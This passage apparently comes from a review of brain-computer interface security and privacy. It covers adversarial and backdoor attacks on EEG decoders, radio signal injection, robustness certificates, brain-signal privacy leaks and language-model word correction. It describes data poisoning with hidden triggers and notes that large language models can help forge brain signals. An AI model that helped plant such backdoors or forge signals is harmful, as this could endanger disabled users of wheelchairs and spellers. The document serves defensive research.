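How much the attacker knows also matters. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Physiological Computing*, distinguish attackers who know the whole model, those who know part of it or some of its training data, and those who can only feed it signals and see the output. They consider the last case the most realistic and the most difficult. An attacker could get that access by buying the product. Attacking an EEG login may take even less feedback. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Neural Biomarker Identification Systems* (2026) studies an attacker who sees only whether the system accepts or rejects a signal. A manufacturer knows its own model completely, so it can and should test against the best-informed attacker.

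### Altered recordings and hijacked spellers

Research on this problem began with Zhang and Wu (2019), in *On the Vulnerability of CNN Classifiers in EEG-Based BCIs*. They used public recordings of people who were looking for a target image, noticing an error or imagining a movement, and attacked three neural networks that classify such signals. They assumed that the attacker could alter the signal after it was cleaned but before it reached the decoder, for example at the headset's transmitter or the receiver. Small alterations substantially reduced accuracy in most cases, even when the attacker knew neither the model nor its training data. The attack could work without this knowledge because an input that fools one model often fools another trained for the same task, so an attacker can develop the alterations on a substitute model.

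The attack would have been hard to carry out on a working BCI. Each alteration depended on the recording it was meant to change, and an attacker who waits for the complete recording may be too late to change it. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for CNN Classifiers in EEG-Based BCIs* (2019) addressed this with a single template prepared in advance.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020) then showed in *Tiny noise, big mistakes* that an attacker could choose which wrong answer an EEG speller gave, as well as cause an error. EEG spellers let people type by looking at letters on a screen. One kind flashes rows and columns of letters and detects the brain's response when the wanted letter lights up. Another kind flickers each letter at its own rate and looks for the wanted letter's rate in the EEG. The researchers built templates from a user's earlier recordings and added them to later recordings.

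In the main test of the flashing speller, two people typed the correct letter 91% and 93% of the time without an attack. Under attack, their accuracy fell to 4% and 5%, and the speller produced the attacker's letter 95% and 91% of the time. With random noise of the same energy, their accuracy was 92% and 91%, so testing with random noise alone would not have revealed the vulnerability.

For the flickering speller, the researchers picked the eight people out of 35 for whom it worked best. The attacker succeeded 70% to 100% of the time with six of them, but only 58% and 17% of the time with the other two. The researchers attributed the variation to individual differences, so a test on a few users could easily overstate or understate the attack's success rate. Both spellers used classical signal processing rather than deep neural networks, so returning to an older, simpler decoder does not by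 itself protect users.

The attacks still required a lot of access. Zhang and colleagues needed recordings that matched the user or the model and, for the flashing speller, precise timing. When the template arrived late, the user's accuracy recovered quickly, so keeping the timing secret may help defend this kind of speller. The flickering speller was much less sensitive to delay.

A user would also see the wrong letters appear and would probably stop typing, which is a safeguard for someone who can call for help. But a person with advanced ALS may have no other way to report that the speller is broken, and doctors might conclude that the patient can no longer communicate.

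### Backdoors planted during training

Meng, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces Are Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks*, studied interference that begins earlier, in the training data. They assumed that an attacker could insert altered recordings into that data and later add a faint electrical pattern, the trigger, to a user's signal. The attacker did not need to see the rest of the training data or know when a trial would start. The attacker could be an insider or an outsider who publishes a poisoned dataset for developers to download. Developers rarely look at raw EEG, and even if they did, they would find it hard to tell an altered recording from a valid one by eye.

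The team tested several decoders on three public datasets, using poisoned recordings equal to about a tenth of the training data. With EEGNet, a small neural network that many EEG researchers use, the strongest trigger tested made between 87% and 98% of the attacked signals produce the output the attacker wanted. On ordinary signals, the poisoned EEGNet models were within one percentage point of the accuracy of models trained on clean data, so a buyer who checked only ordinary accuracy would have accepted them.

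Ordinary accuracy sometimes fell. On one dataset, the weakest trigger reduced a classical decoder's accuracy from 64% to 48%, a drop that a routine test would probably have revealed. Another classical decoder, for imagined movement, seemed more resistant in the main experiment, where the attack succeeded at most 38% of the time. But the rate rose to 87% in a different version of the test, so this decoder cannot be considered safe.

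The decoders chose between two options, and EEGNet was right only 62% to 67% of the time on ordinary signals, partly because the researchers tested it on people whose data was not used to train it. A decoder tuned to one user would normally do better, but the study does not show whether such a decoder would be as easy to poison. The researchers added the trigger to saved recordings and left a test with real hardware for later. *Adversarial Filtering Based Evasion and Backdoor Attacks to EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Meng, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), by members of the same group, continues this work by filtering the signal both to plant backdoors and to make already trained models misclassify it.

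Poisoned data is a bigger worry now that developers train foundation models, which are large general models, on pooled EEG recordings from many sources. A company that adapts such a model to its own device may know little about the data behind it. Public models also help attackers who never touch the training data. *SW-ProxyCE* (2026) examines signal alterations that an attacker prepares using a public EEG encoder, the part of a model that turns raw signals into features. These alterations can carry over to private decoders built on the same encoder, even if the attacker never queries them, so keeping a decoder secret gives less protection than a company might expect.

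### False brain waves by radio

The attacks described so far needed access to the data. *Brain-Hack* (Armengol-Urpi, Kovacs and Sarma, 2023) demonstrates one that does not. The attack sends radio signals that the physical structure of the EEG equipment picks up like an antenna, so false brain waves enter along with the real ones. It worked on research-grade, open-source and consumer headsets. It made a virtual keyboard type any character the attacker chose, crashed a drone and caused a meditation program to falsely report a calm state. This is stronger evidence than an altered file because the false signal passed through real electronics and took control of a working application.

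In *A First Look at the Security of EEG-based Systems and Intelligent Algorithms*, Hossen, Tu and Hei (2023) tested seizure detectors, whose mistakes can affect treatment. They transmitted from about a metre away and assumed the attacker knew nothing about the detector. Before the attack, six detectors classified between 97% and 99% of recordings correctly. When the researchers injected noise resembling a brain rhythm, accuracy fell to between 20% and 67%. Seizures made up a fifth of the dataset, so a detector that called every recording a seizure would score 20%. Most of the errors were false alarms, but the researchers warn that an attack could also hide a real seizure.

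The set-up limits what can be concluded from these numbers. The researchers attached the electrodes to a watermelon instead of a human head because it is safe and cheap and its surface conducts electricity. They then scaled the signals the electrodes picked up and added them to an existing set of patient recordings. The experiment shows that radio signals can get into the equipment and that signals of this kind can mislead detectors, but no detector was monitoring a person during the attack.

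Shielding is impractical on a wearable and does not always stop a deliberate attack. A filter can remove a simple repeating signal that stands out from the rest of the EEG. Noise in the same frequency range as a brain rhythm is harder to deal with, because filtering it out also removes information the detector needs.

### The NERVE attacks

In September 2026, Tarkhani, Madhavapeddy and colleagues brought these lines of research together and added 17 new attack instances. They built a testing framework called EEGle, which uses AI to help analyse BCI security. They call the whole class NERVE, an acronym for five kinds of attack. An attacker can forge a plausible brain signal, shift the timing of a real one, replay an old one, exploit the radio link and software, or plant a backdoor. The backdoors make Meng's result more worrying, because their triggers can look like an eye blink, a muscle twitch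 or mains interference, all of which are common in EEG.

The main demonstration used the BCI game from Cybathlon 2024, a competition for people with disabilities who use assistive technology. Players move a cursor, steer a wheelchair and operate an ice machine with a robotic arm. Madhavapeddy reports that the team took over all three tasks in about eight seconds, using replayed signals, altered replays and entirely synthetic ones. In the ice machine task, a wrong classification tipped the arm over. The demonstration shows that false signals can trigger an action, but because it took place in a game, it doesn't show how often a real wheelchair would fail to stop them.

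Madhavapeddy also writes that attackers no longer need expertise in neuroscience, because large language models (LLMs) can supply the physiological details of a forged signal. Earlier attacks on decoders came from specialists in EEG and machine learning. Madhavapeddy does not compare novices with and without an LLM, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Manufacturers still shouldn't assume that attackers will know nothing about the brain.

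The defences cover only part of the problem. A radio link that authenticates each message and rejects old ones should stop a simple replay, but not a false signal that enters at the electrodes. The data-flow controls from the team's 2022 study protect the software around the decoder, but not the decoder. Madhavapeddy knows of no published protection against some of the attacks, including those that shift the timing.

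### What recorded EEG leaves unproved

None of these studies attacked the decoder of an implanted BCI. Implants record different signals, often with much less noise, and their electrodes sit inside the body, where a radio signal may have a weaker effect. Their decoders also learn from one person over months. These decoders are probably not immune, since the weakness comes from how models combine many inputs, but the success rates for EEG don't show how often attacks on implants would succeed.

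Tests on recorded signals also leave out the user's reactions. In daily use, a person who sees the cursor go the wrong way tries to correct it. This could weaken an attack that depends on a fixed pattern, but it could also make the signals harder to decode if the user becomes frustrated. Accuracy over a thousand trials is a poor measure of danger because the harm from a single error depends on the device. Someone using a speller usually has time to notice a mistake, while one wrong command to a wheelchair on a busy street may cause serious harm.

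A useful next test would be to send interference through the complete device while a person uses it in a safe setting, for example to steer a simulated wheelchair. Testers should measure how many signals the decoder misreads, how long the wrong movement lasts, and whether the user manages to stop it. For an implant, engineers could begin with a bench model of the electrodes and amplifier, so the first round needs no patients.

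### Making the decoder harder to fool

The most common defence is adversarial training. The developer creates altered recordings, labels them with the correct answer and adds them to the training data, so that the decoder learns to ignore the alterations. In many fields this makes a model somewhat less accurate on ordinary inputs, and users of an already imperfect BCI may not want to lose more accuracy.

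*Alignment-Based Adversarial Training (ABAT)* (2024) suggests that decoders may not have to lose accuracy to become more robust. The method first aligns the data by adjusting recordings from different people or sessions so that their overall statistics match, then applies adversarial training. In tests on five EEG datasets and three neural networks, the combination improved both accuracy and robustness. The tests included decoding across sessions, where signals have had time to change. ABAT is one of the more practical defences because a manufacturer would want the alignment anyway.

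The design of the decoder may help too. Chowdhury and Hossain (2026), in *Making Brain-Computer Interfaces More Secure*, found that their own small network resisted attacks better than three established EEG networks on two datasets. However, this study and the work on ABAT measure resistance only to the attacks that the researchers chose to run. Zhang and colleagues warned in 2020 that a stronger attack may break such defences. A fair test must let the attacker know about the defence and adapt to it.

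Another approach is to detect altered inputs and refuse to act on them. *SAFE* (2026), a paper on training decoders without pooling users' recordings, cites work by Gunawardena and colleagues that combined adversarial training with detection and made BCIs more robust against attackers with no knowledge of the model. However, even a detector with high accuracy can interrupt the user often. A BCI that makes one decision a second for eight hours makes 28,800 decisions a day. If the detector wrongly rejects 1% of ordinary signals, it would interrupt the user 288 times a day, and the user might well switch it off.

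Neither method is designed to find a backdoor, so developers also need to know where their data and pretrained models came from. Bagley and colleagues recommend signatures and supplier audits for hardware and firmware, and both make sense for datasets and models too. A developer can record who collected each dataset, check that the file has not changed since, and refuse a pretrained model whose maker cannot say what went into it. As with firmware, though, a signature will still be valid if someone working for the supplier poisoned the dataset or model.

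Developers can reduce this risk by testing the decoder on recordings that they collected themselves and never used for training. They can add ordinary blinks, muscle activity and electrical interference to these recordings and check whether the decoder repeatedly switches to the same command. This might expose triggers like the ones in the NERVE study, but it cannot rule out triggers that the developers did not test.

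### Drift and slow tampering

All of these checks compare new signals with a baseline, but normal signals drift over time. A drift detector cannot distinguish slow tampering from natural change because it detects only the change, not its cause. If it compares each day's signals with the previous day's, it can miss small changes that add up to a large one. If it compares them with the original calibration, it will catch the large change but also raise alarms over harmless drift. A stricter threshold catches more tampering but causes more false alarms, and no threshold can separate tampering from drift when both produce the same signals.

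A loss of accuracy also does not show whether a decoder was attacked or had a fault. *When Certificates Fail*, an audit by Jasmeet Singh Bindra examined in the next part of this section, tested simulated faults as well as deliberate attacks. Strong noise in one frequency band reduced a decoder's accuracy by 32 percentage points and the loss of some channels reduced it by 29, compared with 26 for the audit's moderate attack. Short timing shifts reduced it by less than two points on average. This is consistent with the NERVE result, because an attacker would choose a shift that harms a particular decoder. A test with a few arbitrary delays could therefore miss the problem.

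Recalibration is the riskiest moment, because it may train the decoder on the attacker's signals. Some systems use the old decoder's guesses as labels for the new data, so one mistake can reinforce the next. Meng and colleagues trained their models once and did not study gradual poisoning, but their results are a good reason to treat recalibration data as carefully as the original training data.

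To tell drift from tampering, a clinic needs evidence beyond the signal itself. It can ask the user to make a few movements or type a sentence whose correct output is known. It can also inspect the electrodes, look for unexplained access to the software and compare the new decoder with a protected copy of the old one. Errors that all favour the same command would deserve a closer look, although a failing electrode can cause them too. These checks take time and effort from a user who may already be tired of recalibrating, so the maker has to decide how often they are worth doing. They matter most before an update that the user cannot easily reverse.

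### What a robustness certificate proves

Tests can cover only the attacks that somebody tries. A robustness certificate goes further by proving something about every possible change to the input up to a chosen size. One common kind uses a number L, which limits how sensitive the model is. If the input changes by some amount, the output can move by at most L times that amount:

change in output ≤ L × change in input

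A certificate that limits how much a decoder's output scores can change may appeal to regulators, but whether it protects the user depends on how close the decoder's decision was. Suppose a decoder gives "left" a score of 2.0 and "right" a score of 1.4, so it chooses "left" by a margin of 0.6. Suppose also that the scores can move by at most L = 10 times the change in the input, and that the input may change by up to 0.25. The certificate then proves that the scores will move by no more than 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. This limit is larger than the margin, so the certificate doesn't rule out a switch to "right".

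Now an attacker changes the input so that "left" drops to 1.7 and "right" rises to 1.9, and the decoder chooses "right". The pair of scores has moved a distance of about 0.58, well below 2.5, so the certificate still holds even though the wheelchair turns the wrong way.

The certificate guarantees the decision only if the gap between the two scores must shrink by less than the margin. In the worst case, one score falls while the other rises, and the gap shrinks by √2 times the total movement. Here that is about 3.5, far more than the margin of 0.6, so the certificate does not guarantee the decision. If L were 1 instead of 10, the gap could shrink by only about 0.35, and "left" would be safe. A bound larger than the margin does not prove that an attack exists.

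L is often much larger than it needs to be because of how engineers calculate it. They often find the most that each layer of a neural network can magnify a change, then multiply these numbers together. If each of four layers can at most double a change, L is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. But there may be no change that all four layers double, so the real limit could be 3 or 4. The bound of 16 would still be correct, but too loose to be of much use.

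### Bindra's audit of EEG decoders

Bindra tested this problem on real EEG in July 2026. In the main experiment, Bindra trained a separate EEGNet decoder for each of nine people to recognise four kinds of imagined movement, then tested it on recordings from a different session. On unaltered signals, the decoders were right 59.4% of the time on average, compared with 25% for guessing. The simulated attacker had full access to the decoder and searched for the most damaging change to the signal within a size limit, called the budget.

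At the smallest budget, accuracy fell by 5.7 percentage points. At the moderate budget, it fell by 25.7 points, to about 34%, which means the decoders lost well over a third of their correct answers. The paper's abstract gives this drop as "25.7%", meaning percentage points. At the largest budget, accuracy was about 3%, much worse than guessing, because the attack steered the decoders away from the right answer.

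The certificate passed for all nine people at every budget. It checked only that the output had moved by no more than L times the input change, and if L is a correct upper limit, a decoder will pass no matter how many mistakes it makes. The only warning came from a separate calculation by Bindra, which found that no correct decision had a large enough margin to be guaranteed at any budget above zero.

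The paper overstates its findings when it describes the gap between certificate and performance as independent of the type of decoder. Two classical decoders also lost 33.5 and 24.4 points of accuracy under the moderate attack, which is good evidence that fragility is not limited to neural networks. But Bindra did not compute certificates for them, so these results do not show that a certificate would have passed. Bindra also acknowledges that part of the gap comes from a loose value of L and that tighter methods might narrow it.

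Someone approving a device should ask the manufacturer to report the share of correct decisions its certificate guarantees, the size of interference it assumed, and why real interference is likely to stay within that limit. Bindra applied the changes after the signal had been cleaned, so the audit does not show how strong a radio signal or how bad an electrode fault would have to be to cause the same loss.

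The audit also tested whether a decoder trained to classify movements keeps other information about the brain signal. Bindra compared networks trained only to classify with networks also trained to reconstruct the original EEG. Reconstruction can be measured by the average error at each moment in the waveform, the correlation between the original and the copy, or the error in the strength of each frequency. The table shows how these measures changed when training included different reconstruction goals.

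| Reconstruction goal added to training | Waveform error | Correlation | Frequency error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waveform only | −0.113 (better) | +0.076 (better) | +1.748 (worse) |
| Waveform and full frequency spectrum | +0.006 (little change) | −0.029 (worse) | −2.215 (better) |
| Waveform and selected frequency bands | +0.115 (worse) | −0.035 (worse) | −1.211 (better) |

Training for an accurate waveform made the frequencies less accurate and slightly reduced classification accuracy, from 49.4% to 47.8%. Training for accurate frequencies lost the gains in waveform accuracy. The columns use different scales, so an increase of 1.7 in one is not necessarily worse than an increase of 0.1 in another.

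Bindra concludes that a decoder cannot preserve both kinds of fidelity at once. The experiment supports a weaker claim, since it tested only three training goals and did not vary the weight given to each part. It is also unclear how much this matters to a user. Someone who only wants to move a cursor may lose nothing if the decoder discards most of the waveform, but a doctor checking the same signal for signs of a seizure might lose a great deal. A manufacturer that claims its model "preserves the neural signal" should therefore say which measure it used and why that measure suits the device's purpose.

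Keeping more of the signal can be a privacy risk, because some of it may identify the user. For this part of the audit, Bindra used a separate dataset of EEG recorded from 15 people during an emotion experiment. A network learned to recognise emotions from features of the EEG, and a second, simpler model then predicted the person's identity from the network's internal representation. The second model was right 48.1% of the time, compared with 6.7% for random guessing. When Bindra shuffled the identity labels as a control, its accuracy fell to chance.

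The simple model learned from two recording sessions and identified people in a third, so it was not just matching neighbouring pieces of the same recording. Three other types of model also did much better than chance, identifying the right person 35% to 43% of the time. But the models always chose from the same 15 people, which is far easier than finding a stranger in a large database, and Bindra ran the test with only three random starting points. Removing the 12 directions in the representation that best distinguished the people reduced the simple model's accuracy by about 18 percentage points, to about 30%, without harming emotion recognition.

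## Limiting what recorded brain signals reveal

A brain recording made for one purpose can reveal unrelated information. Bindra's emotion-recognition network, for example, held enough information to tell its users apart. Someone can extract such information from a copy of the recording, without altering a signal or sending a command. The copy can come from an insecure server, as with the sleep mask, or from a company that shares it legally.

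### Guessing secrets from a headset

Martinovic, Davies and colleagues (2012) made the first attempt to extract private facts from a consumer headset, in *On the Feasibility of Side-Channel Attacks with Brain-Computer Interfaces*. They used the P300, a rise in voltage about 300 milliseconds after a person sees something relevant or familiar. They assumed the attacker had written an app for the headset. Such apps could read the raw EEG and choose what appeared on the screen, so the attacker's app could show a series of pictures and look for the one that produced the strongest response.

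The researchers tested this on 28 computer science students. The best first guesses were right about 20% of the time for the first digit of a PIN, where chance is 10%, and almost 60% of the time for the month of birth, where chance is about 8%. The figure was about 30% for the area where a student lived.

The students made the task easier than it would be in real life by memorising a PIN invented for the experiment and, in the location test, counting how often their own area lit up, which strengthens the response. An early test with bank logos failed because the students recognised all of them, and the P300 can show that something is familiar but not why.

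In *Side-channel attacks against the human brain*, Lange, Massart and colleagues (2018) examined whether more data would reveal a whole PIN. Eight people watched their own most-used PIN appear among five random ones. Using a model trained on each person's earlier responses, the researchers could identify the real PIN after 5 to 10 viewings of each code for the people whose PINs were easiest to identify, and after 30 to 40 for most others. One person never gave a usable signal. Without a personal model, the attack needed hundreds of viewings.

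A real attacker would have to choose among 10,000 PINs, not six. Showing each ten times, at one per second, would take about 28 hours. Lange and colleagues concluded that PIN theft by this route is "not yet a very critical threat". They worried more about questions with few possible answers, such as whether the user recognises one face among strangers.

A team at the University of Alabama at Birmingham tried to infer what people typed from signals recorded by a headset. Westry (2017), writing for the university, describes a user who pauses a game and logs in to a bank without taking off the headset. The headset picks up brain activity and eye, hand and head movements, all of which vary with the key pressed. Twelve people typed random PINs and passwords. After the software had learned from 200 characters, the odds of guessing a four-digit PIN improved from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20, and the odds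 of guessing a six-letter password improved to about 1 in 500.

Those odds make the attack sound more accurate than it was. *Disease Detector* (Mandal and Saxena, 2024) reports 46% accuracy for PINs on a physical keypad and 35% for passwords, for what appears to be the same attack. These are probably rates for single characters, since 0.46⁴ is about 1 in 22 and 0.35⁶ is about 1 in 540, close to the odds above. If so, the software misread more than half of the characters. If a bank blocks the account after three wrong PINs, the attacker would get in at most about 15% of the time. The Alabama team suggested adding noise to the EEG whenever the user types a password, but the user could more simply take off the headset.

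### Health and identity

Brain signals can reveal medical conditions, which users cannot change the way they can change a PIN. Mandal and Saxena used a cheap headset with one electrode on the forehead to distinguish people with epilepsy from healthy people during everyday activities. Their accuracy was 82% when people sat or stood still, 94% during light activity such as walking, and 83% during running and jogging. They warn that attackers who provoke seizures with flashing images could use such a test to choose their victims.

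A test that is highly accurate in an experiment with equal numbers of patients and healthy people can still produce mostly false alarms among the public. Suppose that 1 in 100 headset users has epilepsy and that the test is 94% accurate for patients and healthy people alike. Among 10,000 users, it would flag 94 of the 100 patients but also 594 healthy people, so only about 14% of those flagged would have epilepsy. That is too unreliable for a diagnosis, but an advertiser or insurer might still use the result, which could harm the people wrongly flagged as well as those who have epilepsy.

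The evidence on identity is stronger. *Riemannian Suppression of Cross-Session Identity Leakage in Motor-Imagery EEG* (Muhaimin and Nagarajan, 2026) used public recordings of people imagining movements, with two sessions from each person. The researchers trained models on one session to recognise the same people in the other. From a single trial, the best attack picked the right person 90.8% of the time, both in a group of 9 and in a group of 54, where chance would be 11.1% and 1.9%. When the researchers combined all of a person's trials, accuracy was 100% in the group of 9 and 90.7% in the group of 54.

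This links two recordings to one person but does not supply the person's name. Pernet, Arvaneh and colleagues (2026) insist on this distinction in *An expert consensus on identification likelihood in NeuroImaging data*, and point out that matching gets harder as the number of candidates grows. In one study they cite, researchers tried to match photographs to MRI head scans from which the face had been removed. They succeeded 9.6% of the time with 157 candidates, but only 0.03% with 865,000. EEG matching may not get harder at the same rate, but a result from 54 volunteers is weak evidence that a stranger could be found among millions.

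Removing names does not make recordings anonymous, because one named recording of a person is enough to identify their other recordings. Anyone who can match a named hospital file or headset account to an "anonymous" research session learns who took part and what else the dataset records about them. Age, postcode and diagnosis often accompany brain data and can identify people without any analysis of the signal. Pernet and colleagues excluded these details when their panel rated 34 types of brain data. The panel judged that between 38% and 67% of the types could be shared with minimal restrictions, given suitable safeguards.

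A company could try to remove identifying information from brain recordings. *Bridging Privacy and Utility* (2025) describes an attempt to do this with sleep EEG. Models trained on the original recordings could no longer recognise anyone in the altered ones, but new models trained on the altered recordings could, with accuracy only 21% to 24% lower than before the alteration. A privacy test is therefore of little use unless it lets the attacker retrain on the altered recordings.

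Muhaimin and Nagarajan did allow retraining. Their defence measures how voltages at different electrodes rise and fall together, then adjusts the recordings so that the average and spread of these patterns are similar for everyone. The best of five attacks then identified the right person in 15.6% of trials in the small group and 9.9% in the large one. The main decoders lost 7.0 and 2.1 percentage points of accuracy respectively, and some others lost more. The 9.9% is still five times chance, and an untested attack might do better. The method only makes sessions harder to link, so a company would need something else to hide a diagnosis or a mood.

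### Silently imagined words

Most speech BCIs decode attempted speech, in which the user physically tries to talk. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025) tested whether the same kind of implant also picks up words a person only imagines. They worked with four people whose speech was severely impaired or lost. Three of them imagined sentences from a 50-word vocabulary, and the decoder got 14%, 24% and 33% of the words wrong. With a 125,000-word vocabulary, error rates for the two people tested ranged from 26% to 54%.

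These participants wanted the decoder to work and had helped train it. The researchers also looked for inner speech that participants had not been asked to produce. One participant had to remember a sequence of arrows, and the researchers could detect the arrows' directions in her brain activity, apparently because she was rehearsing them in words. When the task called for visual memory instead, they could no longer detect the directions. Two other participants counted coloured shapes on a screen, and the numbers the decoder produced tended to rise as they counted.

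Decoders trained only on attempted speech also recognised deliberately imagined sentences better than chance, so a speech BCI could output something its user meant to keep silent. When participants thought freely, for instance about a favourite film quote, the output was mostly gibberish. The evidence therefore falls well short of showing that an implant can transcribe private thoughts.

Kunz and colleagues tested two ways to keep a speech decoder from revealing private inner speech. The first was to train an attempted-speech decoder to treat inner speech as silence. This worked on saved recordings, but they have not yet confirmed it in live use. The second was to keep the decoder locked until the user imagines a keyword. It is meant for people who prefer to communicate by inner speech, which is less tiring. The New York Times (2025) reported that the team chose "Chitty Chitty Bang Bang"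 because it wanted a long, unusual phrase. In live tests with one participant, the system handled the keyword correctly in 79 of 80 attempts (98.75%).

The keyword controls what the BCI outputs, but the system has to keep recording and analysing inner speech while locked so that it can detect the keyword. Anyone who obtains the raw signal could run a different decoder that has no lock. The keyword protects well against accidental disclosure, but to guard against an intruder or a dishonest manufacturer, the device would also have to discard what it records while locked.

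### Why old recordings become more revealing

A thief who cannot interpret a brain recording today can keep it until a better decoder exists. Bagley and colleagues compare this to stealing encrypted files in the hope that a future quantum computer will break the encryption. Encryption designed to resist quantum computers would help protect stolen files, but it would not help if the thief already has an unencrypted copy of the recording.

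The best example from Bagley and colleagues is a set of brain scans that researchers had placed in a public archive for unrelated purposes. A later team used the scans to distinguish more than fifty kinds of mental process. The people who agreed to share their scans could hardly have known what the scans would reveal. Bagley and colleagues conclude that a company deciding how long to keep data should consider what decoders may be able to do by the end of that period.

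No decoder can recover information that the electrodes never captured. Kunz and colleagues say decoding free thought may become possible as recording technology improves. Those improvements would not necessarily expose recordings made with today's implants. Old EEG from a cheap headset may never reveal sentences, but it could still reveal an illness that nobody yet knows how to detect in EEG, and the user cannot replace their brain as they would a stolen password.

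### Using brain data to influence someone

Manipulation is influence on a person's mood, judgement or choices that the person has not agreed to or cannot notice. Brain data could help an app time this influence. An app that detected tiredness or anxiety could delay an offer until the user was least likely to think it over, then learn from the response.

Parts of such a system exist. Martinovic and colleagues cite research that used EEG to estimate drowsiness in drivers and mental workload in air-traffic controllers. They also note that the market research company Nielsen bought NeuroFocus, which developed a headset for recording consumers' reactions at home. A market researcher can use a panel's reactions to improve an advertisement for everyone, but choosing the right moment for one person would require a reliable reading of that person's state in daily life. Wellness headsets give only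 rough estimates.

None of these studies documents a company or attacker using someone's brain recordings to time a message, or measures whether doing so would change anyone's choices. A phone already reveals much about its owner's state, such as being awake and shopping at three in the morning. Brain data would give a manipulator an advantage only if it revealed something the phone doesn't.

### What companies allow themselves to do

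*Safeguarding Brain Data* (Genser, Damianos and Yuste, 2024) compared the user agreements of 30 consumer neurotechnology companies with international privacy standards. Twenty-nine of the companies had access to their users' neural data and set no meaningful limits on that access. Almost all could share data with third parties. The Neurorights Foundation, which Yuste chairs, calls the report the first of its kind.

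The foundation campaigns for stronger protection of brain data, but anyone can check the agreements it reviewed. A bigger limitation is that the agreements show only what companies are permitted to do. Some of the 30 may never have sold a recording, and others may leak data they promised to protect. Reading a policy would not have exposed the sleep mask's shared login, for example. The audit also dates from April 2024 and covers only part of a growing market. The Centre for Future Generations has since analysed 271 neurotechnology companies and found a shift towards consumer products, which collect brain data outside healthcare safeguards.

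A more thorough audit would record what each device sends and to whom. It would also ask the company to delete a test user's data and then check whether the data is gone. Neural-data laws could give auditors the power to demand this.

### Comparing the protections

*Revisiting Privacy Preservation in Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, May 2026) proposed four grades of protection strength. PS1 covers basic limits on exposure, PS2 separates parts of the system, PS3 adds statistical noise with a measurable guarantee, and PS4 relies on strong cryptography.

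| Protection | Usual grade | What it prevents | What can still leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting less | PS1 | Leaks of signals that the device never records | Anything else contained in the signals it needs |
| Processing on the device | PS2 | Raw recordings reaching a company's server | Results that the device sends out |
| Federated learning, which trains a shared model without pooling recordings | PS2 | One central store of everyone's recordings | Traces of the recordings in updates to the model |
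| Differential privacy | PS3 | Learning much about one person from a trained model | The signals of people now using the device |
| Computing on encrypted data | PS4 | The server reading the signal | The result, once someone decrypts it |

The grades are useful for comparing technical methods but could mislead a buyer. Collecting less data gets the lowest grade, although a signal that nobody recorded cannot leak. A PS4 system could keep the EEG secret and still send an advertiser an accurate anxiety score. Sun and colleagues warn that strong protection of the input does not make the whole system strong if nobody controls the output.

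Processing on the device has the same problem. Sending apps only simple commands instead of raw EEG would have blocked the attack by Martinovic and colleagues. But a label such as "tired" is more useful for manipulation than the recording it came from. The device should therefore send an app only the result the app needs for its task. This protection is still incomplete, because a spelling app that relies on the P300 needs the same response that the attack exploited.

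**Differential privacy** limits how much a result can depend on any one person. Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one includes a particular person's recordings. For any set of possible results S, the method guarantees that

P(result from D is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(result from D′ is in S)

and the same with D and D′ swapped. A smaller ε means more privacy and usually more noise. If ε is 0.1, including the person can make a result at most about 1.1 times as likely. If ε is 5, the limit is about 148 times, which promises very little.

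The guarantee also depends on what the developer counts as one unit of data. In the smaller dataset that Muhaimin and Nagarajan used, each person contributed 288 trials per session. A developer who protects each trial with ε = 0.1 can guarantee only ε = 28.8 for the whole session, which allows that session's data to change the probability of a given result by a factor of up to about three trillion. A buyer therefore needs to know whether the stated ε applies to a trial or to a person. Protecting all of a person's data takes more noise, and Sun and colleagues note that EEG models, which often learn from few people and weak signals, lose accuracy easily.

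Computing on encrypted data avoids that loss of privacy on the server, but it is slow and restricts the design of the model. These limits may be acceptable for analysing a night's sleep the next morning, but they are a serious obstacle for a BCI that must respond at once.

Deleting recordings is the most direct defence against future decoders, provided that every copy is deleted. A company that has shared a recording may be unable to get it back, and a model trained on the recording can retain traces of it. Deletion can also conflict with safety, because an investigator who suspects slow tampering with a decoder may need the original calibration data for comparison. A maker could keep that small set under separate access controls, with a fixed deletion date, and discard the everyday recordings that no investigation is likely to need.

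## Checking commands when a language model acts for the user

An AI assistant can replace a decoded word, take over part of a movement or carry out a whole task from one request. The more it does, the less work the user has to do, but the harder it is to tell whether the result is what the user wanted.

### Correcting words

In a speech BCI, as Scientific American's *New Brain Device Is First to Read Out Inner Speech* explains, a machine-learning model learns which brain signals go with which sounds for one particular user, then predicts the word. The signals often fit several words, so a typical system also uses a language model to estimate how likely each word is in its sentence. In simplified form:

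score of a word = fit with the brain signal × probability in the sentence

Suppose a user tries to say "I feel old". The signal's match is 0.6 for "old" and 0.4 for "cold", but the language model gives "cold" a probability of 0.03 after "I feel" and "old" only 0.01. Multiplying each match by its probability gives 0.006 for "old" and 0.012 for "cold", so the device says "I feel cold". This kind of correction usually helps, because people usually say likely things. When someone wants to say something unusual, however, it can introduce an error that is hard to notice because the resulting sentence looks normal.

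The best evidence of how this works over time comes from Casey Harrell, the man with ALS who uses the University of California, Davis, speech implant at home. Губайловский, in *Компания Илона Маска Neuralink показала управление ИИ-агентом Grok с помощью мысли*, summarises the two-year results, published in Nature Medicine in June 2026. Harrell used the implant for more than 3,800 hours, about five hours a day, and spoke at 56 words a minute. Accuracy was above 99% in controlled tests and 92% in daily life.

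Researchers can count every error in a controlled test because they know the intended sentence. At home only Harrell knows what he meant, so any accuracy figure for daily life depends on his own judgement. If the 92% refers to words, four or five words would be wrong in every minute of his speech.

Harrell has also tested a UC Davis system that turns brain activity directly into a voice, with no detectable delay. It let him change his intonation and sing simple melodies. According to Neurotech Reports, the researchers compare the older, text-based method to text messaging. A system that speaks immediately has less of the sentence to use as context, so a language model would have fewer chances to correct a word or wrongly replace one, though the user would hear any mistake immediately.

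### Steering towards a guessed goal

An assistant can also share control of a movement. It guesses the goal, for instance from the direction in which the cursor has started to move, and pulls the cursor or robotic arm towards it. In a simple version, the result is a weighted average:

movement = (1 − w) × user's movement + w × assistant's movement

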